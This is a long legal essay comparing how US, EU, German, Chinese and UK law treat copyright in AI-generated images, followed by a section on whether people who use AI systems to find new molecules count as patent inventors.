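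The Office was not persuaded, although Kashtanova had entered "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. One prompt asked for an elderly woman as a hologram inside a *Star Trek* spaceship, but the picture showed a generic science-fiction interior with no elderly person in it. Nixon Peabody's *US Copyright Office limits registration for AI-created Zarya of the Dawn* (2023) explains that the new registration covers the text and the way Kashtanova selected and arranged the words and pictures. The pictures themselves are not protected, so somebody could print one of them on a T-shirt, but copying whole pages would risk infringement.

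Invoke (2025), a company that makes AI image software, used *A Single Piece of American Cheese* to test whether pictures made with its tools could qualify for copyright. Its chief executive, Kent Keirsey, generated an image from a short prompt, then marked one region after another, prompted the software to fill each with something new and chose among the results. He used this technique, called inpainting, for 35 elements, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* (2025).

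The Office refused the first application in August 2024. It reversed that decision on 30 January 2025, after Invoke supplied a time-lapse video of Keirsey at work. The registration covers the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted pieces, and Invoke claimed no rights in any individual piece.

Patry (2025), in *Cheese and AI*, points out that the editing took only ten minutes and didn't change the image much. Winshel (2025), in *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork*, concludes that the standard for arrangement isn't especially high and that a record of the process helps. The decision is an agency's registration, though Invoke called it a "landmark ruling". Its value will be clearer once Invoke sues someone for copying the picture. Someone who copied the pieces but rearranged them might well avoid liability.

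Allen's picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. His application that September named him as sole author and didn't mention AI, but the Office had heard about the picture from the press and asked for his prompts. Allen declined to share them, comparing it to explaining a magic trick. He did describe the kinds of thing they covered, including the subject, tone, colours, composition and period.

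Each time Allen entered a prompt, Midjourney returned a grid of four images, and he used a feature that generated variations on one he liked. The examiner accepted that his retouching in Photoshop had added "new creative authorship", but Allen wouldn't disclaim the underlying Midjourney image, and the Copyright Office issued its final refusal in September 2023.

The Office therefore registered a picture made with ten minutes of inpainting after refusing one made with more than 600 prompts. Edward Lee, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Allen, argues on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World that this distinction is false because inpainting is also prompting. He would ask only whether a person had made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, by any means. Lee is right that inpainting is also prompting, which is why Invoke has no copyright in the slice of cheese. But Keirsey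 decided which parts of the picture to change and which to leave alone, and a viewer can see those decisions in the result. Nothing Allen has disclosed shows that he decided where any particular thing would go.

### Declaring the machine's part

Applicants must tell the Copyright Office if a work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, and exclude that material from the claim. The same rule applies outside AI, so someone who publishes an out-of-copyright novel with a new introduction must exclude the novel. For AI-generated material, the Office says a brief statement is enough, without a list of tools or exact proportions.

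A work can have copyright without registration, but an owner generally has to register before suing for infringement, as the Artificial Inventor Project notes. The registration certificate also creates a legal presumption that the copyright is valid and the facts on the certificate are correct, so a certificate covering material that nobody owns would be unfair to competitors. Applicants who conceal something risk losing the registration. In 2023, a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because its owner had knowingly failed to exclude another person's work.

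This splits a single work into protected and unprotected parts. According to the report, a film with AI-generated special effects has copyright as a whole, but the effects taken separately may not. In *Zarya* the division is easy to see because it is between the words and the pictures. In *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* it would be within the picture, between Midjourney's image and Allen's retouching, and nobody could find it by looking at the finished work. The public can learn from a short disclaimer that such a division exists, but not where it is. Anyone who wanted to copy only the unprotected parts would also need to see the original AI output.

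The rule also depends on applicants being honest about using AI. The Office examines about half a million applications a year, and it learned about Allen's methods because the picture was famous. By January 2026 it had registered thousands of works made with AI, but nobody knows how many others it has registered without knowing AI was used.

### Allen's case against the Office

Allen sued in September 2024. In August 2025 he asked for summary judgment, meaning a decision without a trial, and the Office responded with its own motion on 16 January 2026. Allen filed his last brief on 27 February, according to the Artificial Inventor Project. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026, but none seems to have come by early December.

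Allen says he had a picture in mind and kept revising his prompts until Midjourney produced it. According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he argues that this easily meets the low standard set in *Feist*. He compares himself to Sarony, who also used a machine and, by some accounts, had assistants to stage the scene and work the camera. He accuses the Office of trying to "police a creator's methods", which he says the Supreme Court has forbidden. He also accuses it of a double standard, since photographers get copyright in pictures that depend a good deal on luck.

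The Office answers that most of the picture's originality isn't Allen's, and that it never called the picture unoriginal. The two sides are therefore arguing about different thresholds. Allen says that "at least some" of the work reflects his creative decisions, which might be enough for him to have a copyright in something. But he applied to register the whole picture without a disclaimer, which requires him to have authored nearly all of it, so he could lose even if he is right about *Feist*.

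Allen's complaint about methods is stronger than the Office acknowledges. The Office quotes *Meshwerks* for the rule that judges look "only at the final product, not the process", and uses it to dismiss the 624 prompts as mere effort. Yet the Office had to look closely at the process to decide that Allen wasn't the author, because the product alone doesn't show who determined what. The best way to reconcile these positions is to treat the process as evidence of who made the creative choices, without counting effort as creativity. The Office should then consider what the prompts specified.

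Allen has kept his prompts secret, which may hurt him badly in court, because the judge can consider only the record that the Office had. The Office also says its decision should stand unless it was arbitrary or contrary to law. But since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to interpret statutes without deferring to agencies, so much depends on whether the judge treats authorship by prompting as a question about the meaning of the Copyright Act or about the facts of one picture. Even if Allen wins, the Office argues, the court can only order it to reconsider. IP & Media Law Updates says that would still be a substantial result if it forced the Office to assess each creator's control individually.

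The Office's brief also appears to overstate how little control Allen had. In it, the Office argues that he could only accept or reject whole images, and that nothing in the record shows his first 623 prompts influencing the last one. But the brief itself describes the variations feature as producing images similar in style and composition to the one he picked. Choosing an image therefore let him steer what came next, which gave him a little more control than rerunning the same prompt would have. The Office could reply that a gardener also steers what grows, and in 2011 the Seventh Circuit denied copyright to a wildflower garden because its form came from nature.

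### Paint, a wildlife camera and a commissioned painter

Chance is an accepted part of making art, and Allen's lawyers argue that it has never prevented someone from being the author of a work. They cite *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), which concerned engravings of old paintings. The court suggested that if a clap of thunder made a copyist's hand slip, the copyist could adopt the accidental variation and have copyright in it. The Office replies that this remark wasn't necessary to the decision, and that it applies to accidents in a person's own work, not to adopting what someone or something else has made.

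The usual example of an artist who relied on chance is Jackson Pollock, who couldn't have known exactly where each drop of paint would land. But he picked the colours, decided how many layers to build up and where to add to them, and moved his own arm. If some drops had landed differently, the painting would still have had the colours and layers he gave it. The National Law Review suggests that artists may find the Office's distinction hard to accept, because many of them experiment and keep the lucky accidents. Many artists do work this way, but the accidents happen to something they are already making. Allen had no picture of his own for chance to alter, at least until he opened Photoshop. He even conceded that picking out a shell on a beach may not make it your own.

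A wildlife camera is a harder case. Suppose a photographer straps one to a tree, chooses the angle and the lens, and leaves. A sensor triggers the shutter when a deer walks past, so the photographer chooses neither the deer's pose nor the moment. In its report, the Office held that a photographer remains principally responsible for a picture when a wild animal steps into the frame. If that extends to an automatic camera, the photographer has a copyright even though Allen, who did much more work, does not.

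*Sarony* and *Meshwerks* support this, although it looks odd. The stream is on the left of the picture because the photographer pointed the camera that way, so a person determined at least the background and the framing. The copyright would be correspondingly thin. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures*, another case that both sides cite, the court held that a photographer who had pictured a father carrying his daughter had no rights in their pose, their clothes or the church behind them. If the photographer of the stream had instead thrown the camera out of an aeroplane and kept the best frame, the claim would look much more like Allen's.

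The Office prefers to compare prompting an AI to commissioning a painter. A collector who tells a painter what to depict, rejects several attempts and accepts the last one hasn't painted anything, however exacting the instructions were. The comparison describes what Allen did with Midjourney in 2022 well, but it is less convincing as an argument about who should have the rights. If a court rejects the collector's claim, the painter is still an author and can sell the collector the copyright. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works* notes that the Office's report took its emphasis on control partly from joint authorship cases, where judges decide whether someone shares a copyright with another person. No other person can claim authorship of Allen's picture, so refusing his claim leaves most of it without an owner. The Office can fairly answer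 that copyright was never meant to find an owner for everything, and that an idea doesn't become expression just because no one else has a claim.

The comparison also depends on how the software works. The Office based its conclusion about prompts on "current generally available technology", and said it might decide differently if prompts came to control expression closely. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in a group advising the Office on AI, complained in *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt* that the guidance neglected what current and future AI does. The Office now concedes, in a footnote to its brief, that Allen's case doesn't concern the models released since early 2025, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. Somebody who tells such a model to move the lamp, lengthen the dress and leave everything else alone is using only prompts, but has decided as much about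 the picture as Keirsey did about his.

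## Copyright elsewhere: creative choices and necessary arrangements

Courts in the European Union and China also look for a person's creative choices, but they have disagreed about whether prompts can show them. In 2023 a Beijing court recognised copyright in a portrait that a man had made with prompts and settings alone. In 2026 a Munich court refused it for three logos, although their maker had written a very long prompt for one and revised another step by step. British law also covers works with no human author, and treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author.

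### The author's personal touch

EU legislation harmonised some of the rights that come with copyright but left open what a work needs to qualify for them, as Wolters Kluwer's *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art?* explains. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has decided that case by case. In *Infopaq* (2009), about a firm that reproduced eleven-word extracts from newspaper articles, the court held that a work must be its author's own intellectual creation, and that even eleven words might qualify.

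In *Painer* (2011), newspapers had published a photographer's portraits of a child without the photographer's permission. The Court held that even a realistic portrait leaves room for "free and creative choices". The photographer can give the picture a "personal touch" by choosing the background, pose and lighting, then the framing and angle, and finally how to develop the print. Similar choices had made Napoleon Sarony the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde.

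In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union restated the test for originality in *Mio* and *konektra*, two cases about copied furniture. Choices dictated by technical constraints don't count, and neither do free choices that don't bear the imprint of the author's personality (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements*, 2025). Judges can't presume that a free choice was creative. They have to find the creative choices in the object's shape (IPPT, *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement*, 2025).

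An author's intentions matter only as far as they show in the result, because they "lie within the realm of ideas", in a passage quoted by Rosati (2025), in *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment*. Mishcon de Reya's *Have the copyright tables turned?* likewise reads the ruling as allowing judges to consider the creative process if it is visible in the work. A long series of prompts would therefore count only if it had left something recognisable in the picture. The Court also held that a striking visual effect doesn't by itself make a design a work, which matters for image generators because they produce such effects from almost any prompt.

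### Three logos in Munich

The furniture cases had nothing to do with AI. The first German court to rule on a prompter's claim to authorship, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author?*, was Munich's local court in February 2026. Two acquaintances had been arguing about whether AI output can have copyright. One made three logos with an AI system and warned the other that using them without permission would lead to court, and the other put them on his website. The judge suspected that they were suing partly out of academic interest, but heard the case and went through the prompts in AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026):

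- *A laptop with a law book floating in front of it.* The claimant had typed two lines asking for a "simple but unusual" logo, in which the judge found no creative decision at all.
- *An envelope in front of a building with columns.* The prompt ran to 1,700 characters, but much of it was as general as "modern, minimal, and distinctly original". It left the AI to choose among waves, rays and pulsing forms, and to add colours "if you deem them a good fit".
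- *A handshake with a ringing bell.* The claimant picked one of four suggestions and then asked for changes, such as a more feminine hand and a bell that looked "more artistic".

The claimant compared these revisions to a sculptor's work, chiselling and checking at each stage. The judge thought the long prompt was more like a written brief for a human designer. A prompter is the author only if the creative elements in the prompts dominate the output, so that the whole counts as the prompter's own original creation. Effort was irrelevant, as in American law, and the claimant had to prove the work was creative.

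The third logo is the most debatable. The claimant had asked for a darker hand in a suit sleeve and a lighter one without a sleeve, "to represent diversity". The judge treated such requests as minor influences on a design the AI had already produced. But the contrast between the hands was a free choice that a viewer could see in the logo, and the Court of Justice hasn't required a person's choices to dominate a work. The defendant could answer that the contrast is an idea, and that the AI decided how to draw it. The ruling came from a local court and doesn't bind other courts.

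### Li's portrait

The plaintiff in the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023) had used Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, to make a portrait of a young woman at dusk. He posted it online as "Tenderness Sent by the Spring Breeze". Liu then used it to illustrate a poem, without permission and without the watermark. Li gave the court a video that reproduced how he had made the picture:

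1. He downloaded two add-on models that other people had made for portraits in an Asian style.
2. He typed a list of terms such as "reddish-brown plaits", "film grain" and "golden hour". He added a much longer list of things to avoid, nearly all of it copied from an online forum.
3. He set the picture's height, how closely the software should follow the prompt, and the seed, a number that fixes the random noise from which the image starts. This gave a first picture.
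4. He reduced the influence of one model, then changed the seed by one, then added terms including "shy", "cool pose" and "viewing at camera". The last change produced the picture that Liu used.

The judges accepted that the model had drawn essentially all the lines and colours, but they held that Li had designed the figure through his prompts and the composition through his settings. They also held that his revisions reflected his aesthetic choices and personal judgement. Li showed the court that changing single prompts or settings produced different pictures, and the judges concluded that other people would have made something else. They ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about 70 dollars, according to the South China Morning Post (*Beijing court's ruling that AI-generated content can be covered by copyright*). They also told Li to label the picture prominently as made with AI.

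The courtroom demonstration is weaker evidence than the judges thought. It shows that Li's inputs affected the picture, but not that he determined what it looked like. Changing the seed by one also changes the picture, but nobody can foresee how, so it is closer to rolling dice again than to choosing a pose. The plaits and the evening light are better evidence, at least where they appear because Li asked for them.

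The Beijing judges also rejected the comparison with a commissioned artist, which the US Copyright Office and the Munich court both used against prompters. They reasoned that a commissioned painter has a will and puts personal judgements into the painting, whereas a model has no free will and can't be an author in law. They concluded that the person, as the only possible author, is using the model as a tool. They added that copyright exists to encourage creation, including with the newest tools.

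This is a good reason to rule out the model as author, but it doesn't show that Li is one. The ruling therefore depends on the finding that his own choices were enough, and Chinese courts have since become harder to persuade that a user's choices are sufficient.

### Proof of the creative process

At first other Chinese courts followed the Beijing court. SCL, a British society for technology law, reported that a court in Changshu had applied similar reasoning. According to China Law Insight, the first Chinese court to refuse copyright in AI-generated pictures was in Zhangjiagang. On 19 March 2025 it ruled against a plaintiff named Feng, who had generated three images of butterfly chairs.

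PYMNTS reports that Feng could not reproduce the pictures even with identical prompts, and the court counted this unpredictability against the claim. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025), the court required clear documentation of the creative process, including distinctive choices and modifications to the AI's first output, and Feng didn't have enough. Reproducibility seems the wrong test, though, because a watercolourist couldn't repeat a painting exactly either.

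Later that year the court that had decided Li's case announced a stricter ruling, already upheld on appeal. A creator named Zhou had sued a former business partner over a picture of a cat-shaped crystal pendant. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, Zhou had no records from when the picture was made and tried to recreate it during the lawsuit. The court found that Zhou had worked backwards from the finished image, using a software function that describes pictures in words. It rejected this "after-the-fact simulation" because it didn't reproduce the original prompts.

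Judge Wang Yanjie explained that the burden of proof is the same as for any other work. But making a picture with AI takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, so judges have to check in each case whether the person contributed anything original. Prompts, sketches, successive versions and records of what the user selected or changed can all serve as evidence, and Wang advised creators to make a habit of keeping them. In Zhou's case, records might also have settled a simpler dispute over who worked on the prompts, since the company maintained that both sides had.

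Records don't help a claimant who contributed little to the work. A court in Xinjiang ruled that images generated with a single click aren't works, according to MLex's *China Xinjiang court rejects copyright protection for one-click AI images* (2025), and a complete record of that click would only support the ruling. None of these decisions binds other Chinese courts. Even the eight AI rulings that the Beijing court published as "typical cases" in September 2025 serve only as guidance, according to China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*.

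China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026) reports a lawsuit over the reuse of identical prompts in Midjourney. The court held that the prompts were unprotected ideas because they were unordered lists of common artistic terms. That description fits Li's prompts fairly well. The rulings don't strictly conflict, because Li claimed copyright in the picture and not in the prompts. But if such a list conveys only ideas, those ideas became expression between the list and the picture, a step the model mostly performed. Li's case then depends more on his settings and revisions.

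Chinese courts reached their generous early position by comparing image generators to cameras. In an article on copyright in AI output, *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*, Zhang (2025) objects that a camera mechanically fixes what the photographer has in mind, while a model transforms it "autonomously". Zhang would require an author to have a visualised conception, enough control to make that conception an effective cause of the final expression, and records to prove it. Zhang also warns that if the person with the idea counts as the author, courts may treat that person as the direct infringer when the output copies someone else's work.

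Records have a more limited use under the EU test. They can help a judge recognise a creative choice only if that choice is present in the picture. The American position is similar in practice. Invoke's time-lapse video helped because it pointed to choices visible in the picture.

### The person who made the arrangements

When a computer generates a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work with no human author, section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. Copyright in such a work lasts 50 years from its creation, instead of the usual life of the author plus 70 years.

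The minister responsible told Parliament that the law was the first copyright legislation anywhere to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. The government wanted to give people confidence to invest in AI systems and also had weather maps and statistical data in mind, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar rules.

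A person can make the arrangements for a work without making any creative choices about its expression. The British rule on arrangements uses almost the same words as the legal definition of a film producer, who may organise the money and the crew without deciding how any shot looks. Under this rule, Stephen Thaler might have had a British copyright in his machine's picture, because he built and ran the machine.

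The arranger is harder to identify when one company builds a model and millions of people use it. The government thinks it will usually be the person who typed the prompt. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), one of the few cases on the subject, the High Court ruled that the author of the images shown during a video game of pool was the game's designer. It rejected the player because the player's skill wasn't artistic. A prompter has more influence on the picture than a pool player does, but the company behind the model could still cite the case.

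The provision also has a logical problem, because a work must express a human personality to qualify even though no human is its author. The provision covers only original works, and British courts now define originality much as the Court of Justice does, as the author's own intellectual creation with a "personal touch". The government thinks a court would find some way to apply the provision, since Parliament clearly meant it to have an effect, but admits that nobody knows what an original work without a human author would look like.

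The government's main objection is economic. Copyright encourages people to create things that would otherwise be too costly to make, and AI output now costs very little. The government adds that the United States and China attract more AI investment without such a rule, but this is weak evidence because so much else affects investment. More persuasively, OpenAI said that removing the protection wouldn't affect the company, and the consultation turned up hardly any evidence of people using it.

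Of the people who answered this part of the online survey, 78% opposed keeping it. This figure doesn't measure public opinion, because fewer than half of all respondents answered these questions and the creative industries had circulated template replies for the consultation. Opinion was also less settled than the figure suggests. About a third of respondents answered a question about how removal would affect their own organisations, and 41% of those expected a negative effect. Many thought removal would cause confusion and preferred reform.

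In March 2026 the government proposed to keep monitoring section 9(3) and to remove it if no evidence of its value emerged. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes this as an intention to remove the provision. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, a post on the IPKat blog, calls it a review with a preference for removal, which is closer to the government's wording. In October a committee chair complained in a letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), that it was unclear which minister was in charge of AI and copyright. The chair asked for progress on digital replicas, labelling and other matters but didn't mention section 9(3), so repeal didn't seem imminent.

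### One picture under four laws

Li's portrait is a convenient test because the court recorded exactly how he made it. He changed nothing by hand and revised the picture only through prompts and settings.

| Law | What decides the matter | Likely answer for Li's portrait |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Whether Li determined enough of the expression | No copyright, on the Copyright Office's view of prompts |
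| European Union | Whether his free and creative choices show in the picture | Probably no copyright, if other courts follow Munich |
| China | Whether he made personal choices and can prove it | Copyright, as in 2023, though a stricter court might refuse |
| United Kingdom | The EU question, and failing that, who made the arrangements | Probably copyright, by one route or the other |

The first three answers differ mainly in how they treat the features Li left open, like the shape of the woman's face. The US Copyright Office would attribute those features to the machine. The Munich judge would probably say Li's list of photographic terms left the design to the AI. The Beijing judges agreed that the model had drawn the picture, but they credited Li with directing it because they regarded the model as his tool.

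If Li no longer had his prompts and settings, he would probably lose in China today, as Zhou did. A European judge could still look for his choices in the picture, though it would be hard to tell them from what the model contributed. If Li had painted a new face over the old one, all four laws would probably protect at least the new face.

If he had typed one line and accepted the first result, he would have no copyright in the United States, the EU or China. In Britain he could still claim copyright as the person who made the necessary arrangements, if a court found a way around the originality requirement. Repeal would end that claim, and the European test would then apply to pictures and text. The producer of an AI-generated song would still have rights in the recording, as someone who records birdsong does, because British law protects sound recordings whether or not anyone was creative.

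## Patents: conceiving the invention

In the United States, an inventor is a person who conceived the invention. Conception is the mental part of inventing, and it is complete once somebody has the whole idea in mind. Making the arrangements necessary for an invention doesn't make someone its inventor, though similar arrangements may earn a copyright in Britain. Courts can't observe conception directly, so they reconstruct it from notebooks, drafts and letters, often years later.

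### A settled idea

The usual definition of conception comes from an 1890 treatise, which the Federal Circuit adopted in *Hybritech v. Monoclonal Antibodies* (1986). The inventor must have formed a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete, working invention. In *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), Judge Mayer wrote that this means "a particular solution to the problem at hand", rather than a goal or a research plan. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research. The inventor also needs evidence from the time, because courts don't accept inventors' own accounts of what they were thinking without support.

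The case was about AZT, a known compound that Burroughs Wellcome patented as a treatment for HIV. The company's scientists selected it for screening in October 1984 and found that it worked against two mouse viruses. On 4 February 1985 they sent a sample, under the name "Compound S", to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had a test using live HIV. Two days later the company had a draft patent application, and two weeks after that NIH phoned to say the compound worked.

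Barr and Novopharm, which wanted to sell generic AZT, argued that the NIH scientists were joint inventors because Burroughs Wellcome had only hoped the drug would work until they tested it. The court disagreed about five of the six patents, because the company's draft patent application already set out the compound, its use against HIV and the doses. An inventor needn't know that an invention will work. Finding that out is part of *reduction to practice*, the stage of making the invention and showing that it works. The court sent the sixth patent, on raising patients' T-cell counts, back to the trial judge, who had ruled on it too early.

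For a new substance, the inventor must know its chemical structure and a way to make it. Mayer cited two earlier cases about DNA that codes for human proteins. In both, scientists claimed to have conceived the DNA before they knew its sequence, and they lost. A person who can describe only what a molecule should do hasn't conceived the molecule, which is a problem for anyone who asks an AI system to find one.

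### What falls short of conception

Recognising a problem isn't enough to make someone the sole inventor of its solution. In *VerHoef* (2018), a man making a harness for his dog realised that he needed to connect a cord to the dog's toes, and a veterinarian suggested how. The man argued that he was the sole inventor because he had kept "intellectual domination" over the project. The Federal Circuit refused to endorse that phrase and held that the veterinarian's solution was a significant contribution.

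Carrying out somebody else's idea doesn't make a person an inventor either, even if it takes great skill. The NIH scientists used a cell line they had patented themselves, and Mayer wrote that they were more than a "pair of hands", but they still weren't inventors of the five patents. The exception is an idea that remains unsettled until an experiment succeeds. The experiment then completes the conception, and the person who ran it may be an inventor. This happens mostly in unpredictable fields like chemistry and biology.

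Owning or supervising an AI system does not by itself make someone an inventor, according to the USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024). In one of the patent office's hypothetical examples, described by IPKat (2024), an engineer called Maverick oversaw the training of a general AI system that other people later used to design a part for a remote-controlled car. Maverick had known nothing of the problem they were solving and so was not an inventor.

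### Sharing an invention

Several people can conceive an invention together, with each supplying part of the idea. In *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), the Federal Circuit set out three conditions for a joint inventor, now called the Pannu factors:

1. The person contributed significantly to the conception or reduction to practice.
2. The contribution was not insignificant in quality, compared with the whole invention.
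3. The person did more than explain well-known ideas or the state of the art to the real inventors.

Someone who fails any of these conditions isn't an inventor. Joint inventors needn't contribute equally or work at the same time, and contributing to a single *claim* (one of the numbered statements that define what a patent covers) is enough. The first condition includes reduction to practice because of the exception for experiments that complete an idea, but building the invention doesn't by itself make someone an inventor.

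### The patent office changes its approach

In February 2024 the USPTO extended the Pannu factors, which test whether someone is a joint inventor, to a person working alone with AI. It accepted that an AI system may do things that would make a human an inventor, but it did not treat the AI as a joint inventor. A person had to have contributed significantly to every claim. Presenting a problem to the AI might not be enough, but constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be, and so could building or training an AI system for the specific problem.

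The USPTO's *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer* illustrates this with an imaginary professor, Marisa, who wants a drug that binds to a mutated protein in prostate cancer. A colleague, Raghu, runs about 20,000 known compounds through a ready-made AI system that predicts how strongly each will bind. Marisa picks the top six, and her postdoctoral fellow, Naz, makes and tests them. The best one also binds to the healthy form of the protein, so Marisa and Naz redesign it. They are the inventors of the new compound. Raghu, who entered the data and sorted the results, is not an inventor, and neither is Lauren, who trained the AI system for general use.

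In another version, Raghu builds a new AI system for this problem, and Marisa defines the target properties. The AI produces the structure of the final compound. Raghu and Marisa are both inventors this time, although neither designed the molecule, because the system they built was an essential step towards it. The office didn't cover what may be the most common case, in which a ready-made system proposes a new molecule and the user tests it and claims it unchanged.

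In November 2025, under a new director, the USPTO withdrew all of its 2024 guidance. It reasoned that the Pannu factors determine which of several people are joint inventors, and an AI system isn't a person, so the factors don't apply when one person works with AI. The office now considers only whether that person conceived the invention in the ordinary sense, with knowledge of every feature of the claim. It says AI systems may "provide services and generate ideas" but remain tools. If several people are involved, the Pannu factors still apply among them.

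The change also had a political motive. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach* (2025) quotes the office as saying it was implementing a January 2025 executive order, which required agencies to revise the previous administration's AI policies. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that the case law hadn't changed. They compare the new notice to a "point of emphasis" in sport, when officials apply the same rules differently. They expect examiners to be more willing to grant patents.

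The office is right that the Pannu court had only humans in mind. Its new approach looks stricter than the old one but could well be easier to satisfy. A lone inventor now needs the complete conception, where a significant contribution used to be enough. But the AI's ideas no longer count against the inventor, because the office treats them as help the inventor received. The office supports this with an 1853 case about Samuel Morse's telegraph, in which the Supreme Court held that it made no difference whether Morse got his information from books or from talking to experts. The case is a good precedent for a scientist who uses AI to fill gaps in a plan, but it is less convincing when the AI supplies the whole solution, because Morse used what he learned in an invention of his own.

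Bloomberg Law's *How Do You Characterize AI's Contributions in Drug Discovery?* makes a related criticism: the new guidance is straightforward for a single inventor but neglects both the collaborative way people discover drugs and the differences between AI models. Neither notice binds the courts. In *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, written in the summer of 2026, the patent lawyers Goldstein and Holman (2026) still described court challenges to AI-assisted patents as yet to come.

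### A chemist and 500 candidates

Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a small molecule that will bind to a protein involved in a disease. The AI returns the structures of 500 candidates. The chemist makes 20 of them by standard methods, tests them and finds that one binds well. The molecule is new, and the chemist's employer wants to patent it.

Researchers have already done something similar on a larger scale. Goldstein and Holman describe a 2025 project in which an AI system generated nearly 30 million structures for possible antibiotics. The researchers, with or without the AI's help, narrowed these down to 22 to make and test. One of them, DN1, had a structure nobody knew before the AI generated it, and it was potent against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*.

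When our chemist typed the request, they had a goal but no molecule, so they had not yet conceived the invention. Once the list arrived, the chemist knew 500 structures and could make any of them, but it is doubtful that this amounts to conception. Under the 2025 approach, the employer has a fair case, because the chemist now knows every feature of the claimed molecule and the AI was only a tool. Under the 2024 approach, the chemist would have to show that choosing and testing the 20 structures was a significant contribution. It would help if the chemist had chosen them by chemical judgement instead of taking the top of a ranking.

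In a narrower prompt, the chemist specifies the core of the molecule and where each group of atoms should attach, and asks the AI to fill one remaining position from a familiar set of options. Conception is probably present, because any competent chemist could have done the rest. If the chemist instead specifies where on the protein the molecule should bind, plus its ideal weight and solubility, conception is still doubtful, because these instructions, though better, describe what the molecule should do and leave its structure open.

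A prompt's length is therefore not a reliable measure of how narrow it is. The people who wrote Anthropic's 30,000-token prompt are the most likely candidates for inventors of the resulting protein designs, but they would have a much stronger claim if the prompt had specified features of the proteins instead of leaving the design to Claude.

Suppose the successful molecule also binds to a protein it shouldn't. The chemist works out why, replaces one group of atoms and gets a molecule that binds only to the target. The chemist has conceived the new molecule, just as Marisa and Naz conceived their invention. This gives the employer a reason to have somebody slightly alter every promising output, whether or not it needs altering. But a trivial change might not count as a significant contribution, and a claim limited to the altered molecule may leave competitors free to sell the original. If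 the AI also suggested the alteration, it is again doubtful that the chemist conceived the new molecule.

In the final case, an AI agent does the laboratory work as well. It designs molecules, has robots make and test them, learns from the failures and sends the chemist a report naming the best one. Goldstein and Holman give a real example from 2026, a Tencent system that generated, made, tested and improved versions of an enzyme until one stayed active at about 85°C. If the chemist only set the goal, no human seems to have conceived the invention, at least until somebody reads the report. It would be strange if reading it were enough, since the first person to read the report would then be the inventor.

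Whether a person conceived the invention can also depend on what the patent claims. AZT was an old compound, and Burroughs Wellcome's invention was its use against HIV. If the AI proposes a molecule for one disease and the chemist realises it should also treat another, the chemist has conceived that second use, even if the molecule has no human inventor.

### Whether recognising a result is enough

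Courts require somebody to recognise an invention. A person who makes a useful substance by accident and throws it away without noticing hasn't conceived anything. The dispute is over whether recognition is also enough when a machine has done everything else.

The best precedent for the chemist is probably *Bergendahl v. Sasai*, a 2016 decision by the patent office's appeal board. As Goldstein and Holman describe it, nobody had previously conceived the active compound, so the researcher who identified it among several structures was its inventor. The chemist can make the same argument about a molecule from an AI system. Courts treat conception as an act of the human mind, so the AI can't have conceived the molecule, and the chemist was the first person to understand what it was.

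Other precedents point the other way. In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), MacMillan screened compounds and was the first to confirm that one of them was active. The court held that Moffett was the inventor because Moffett had already thought of its structure. In *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010), the Federal Circuit held that appreciating what somebody else had made was not conception. The USPTO relied on *Solvay* in 2024 when it wrote that a person who merely recognises an AI's output as an invention is "not necessarily an inventor", especially if the output's usefulness would be apparent to anyone in the field.

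These cases are consistent, because the person who recognised the invention lost only where another person had conceived it first. The chemist's case therefore depends on whether the AI is more like Moffett or a lucky accident. Legally it resembles the accident, since no other human has a claim to the invention, but in practice it resembles Moffett, because it proposed a specific structure for a specific purpose.

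The AZT case counts against the chemist. The NIH scientists were the first to learn that AZT worked against HIV, but they weren't inventors because they had only confirmed an existing idea. If confirming a human's proposal isn't conception, it's hard to see why confirming a machine's proposal should be. The chemist could reply that the AZT patents already had inventors, while this molecule will have none unless recognition counts as conception. That is a reason to want an inventor, but it doesn't show that the chemist conceived the molecule.

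A more promising argument is that the chemist learned something from the tests. Gordon Freeman, whose work was at issue in *Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020), identified a protein sequence with an automated database search. He then ran experiments which showed that several kinds of tumour carry the protein, a finding that went well beyond the search result. The USPTO cited him as an example of an experimenter who qualified as a joint inventor of a cancer treatment even though he hadn't conceived the treatment itself.

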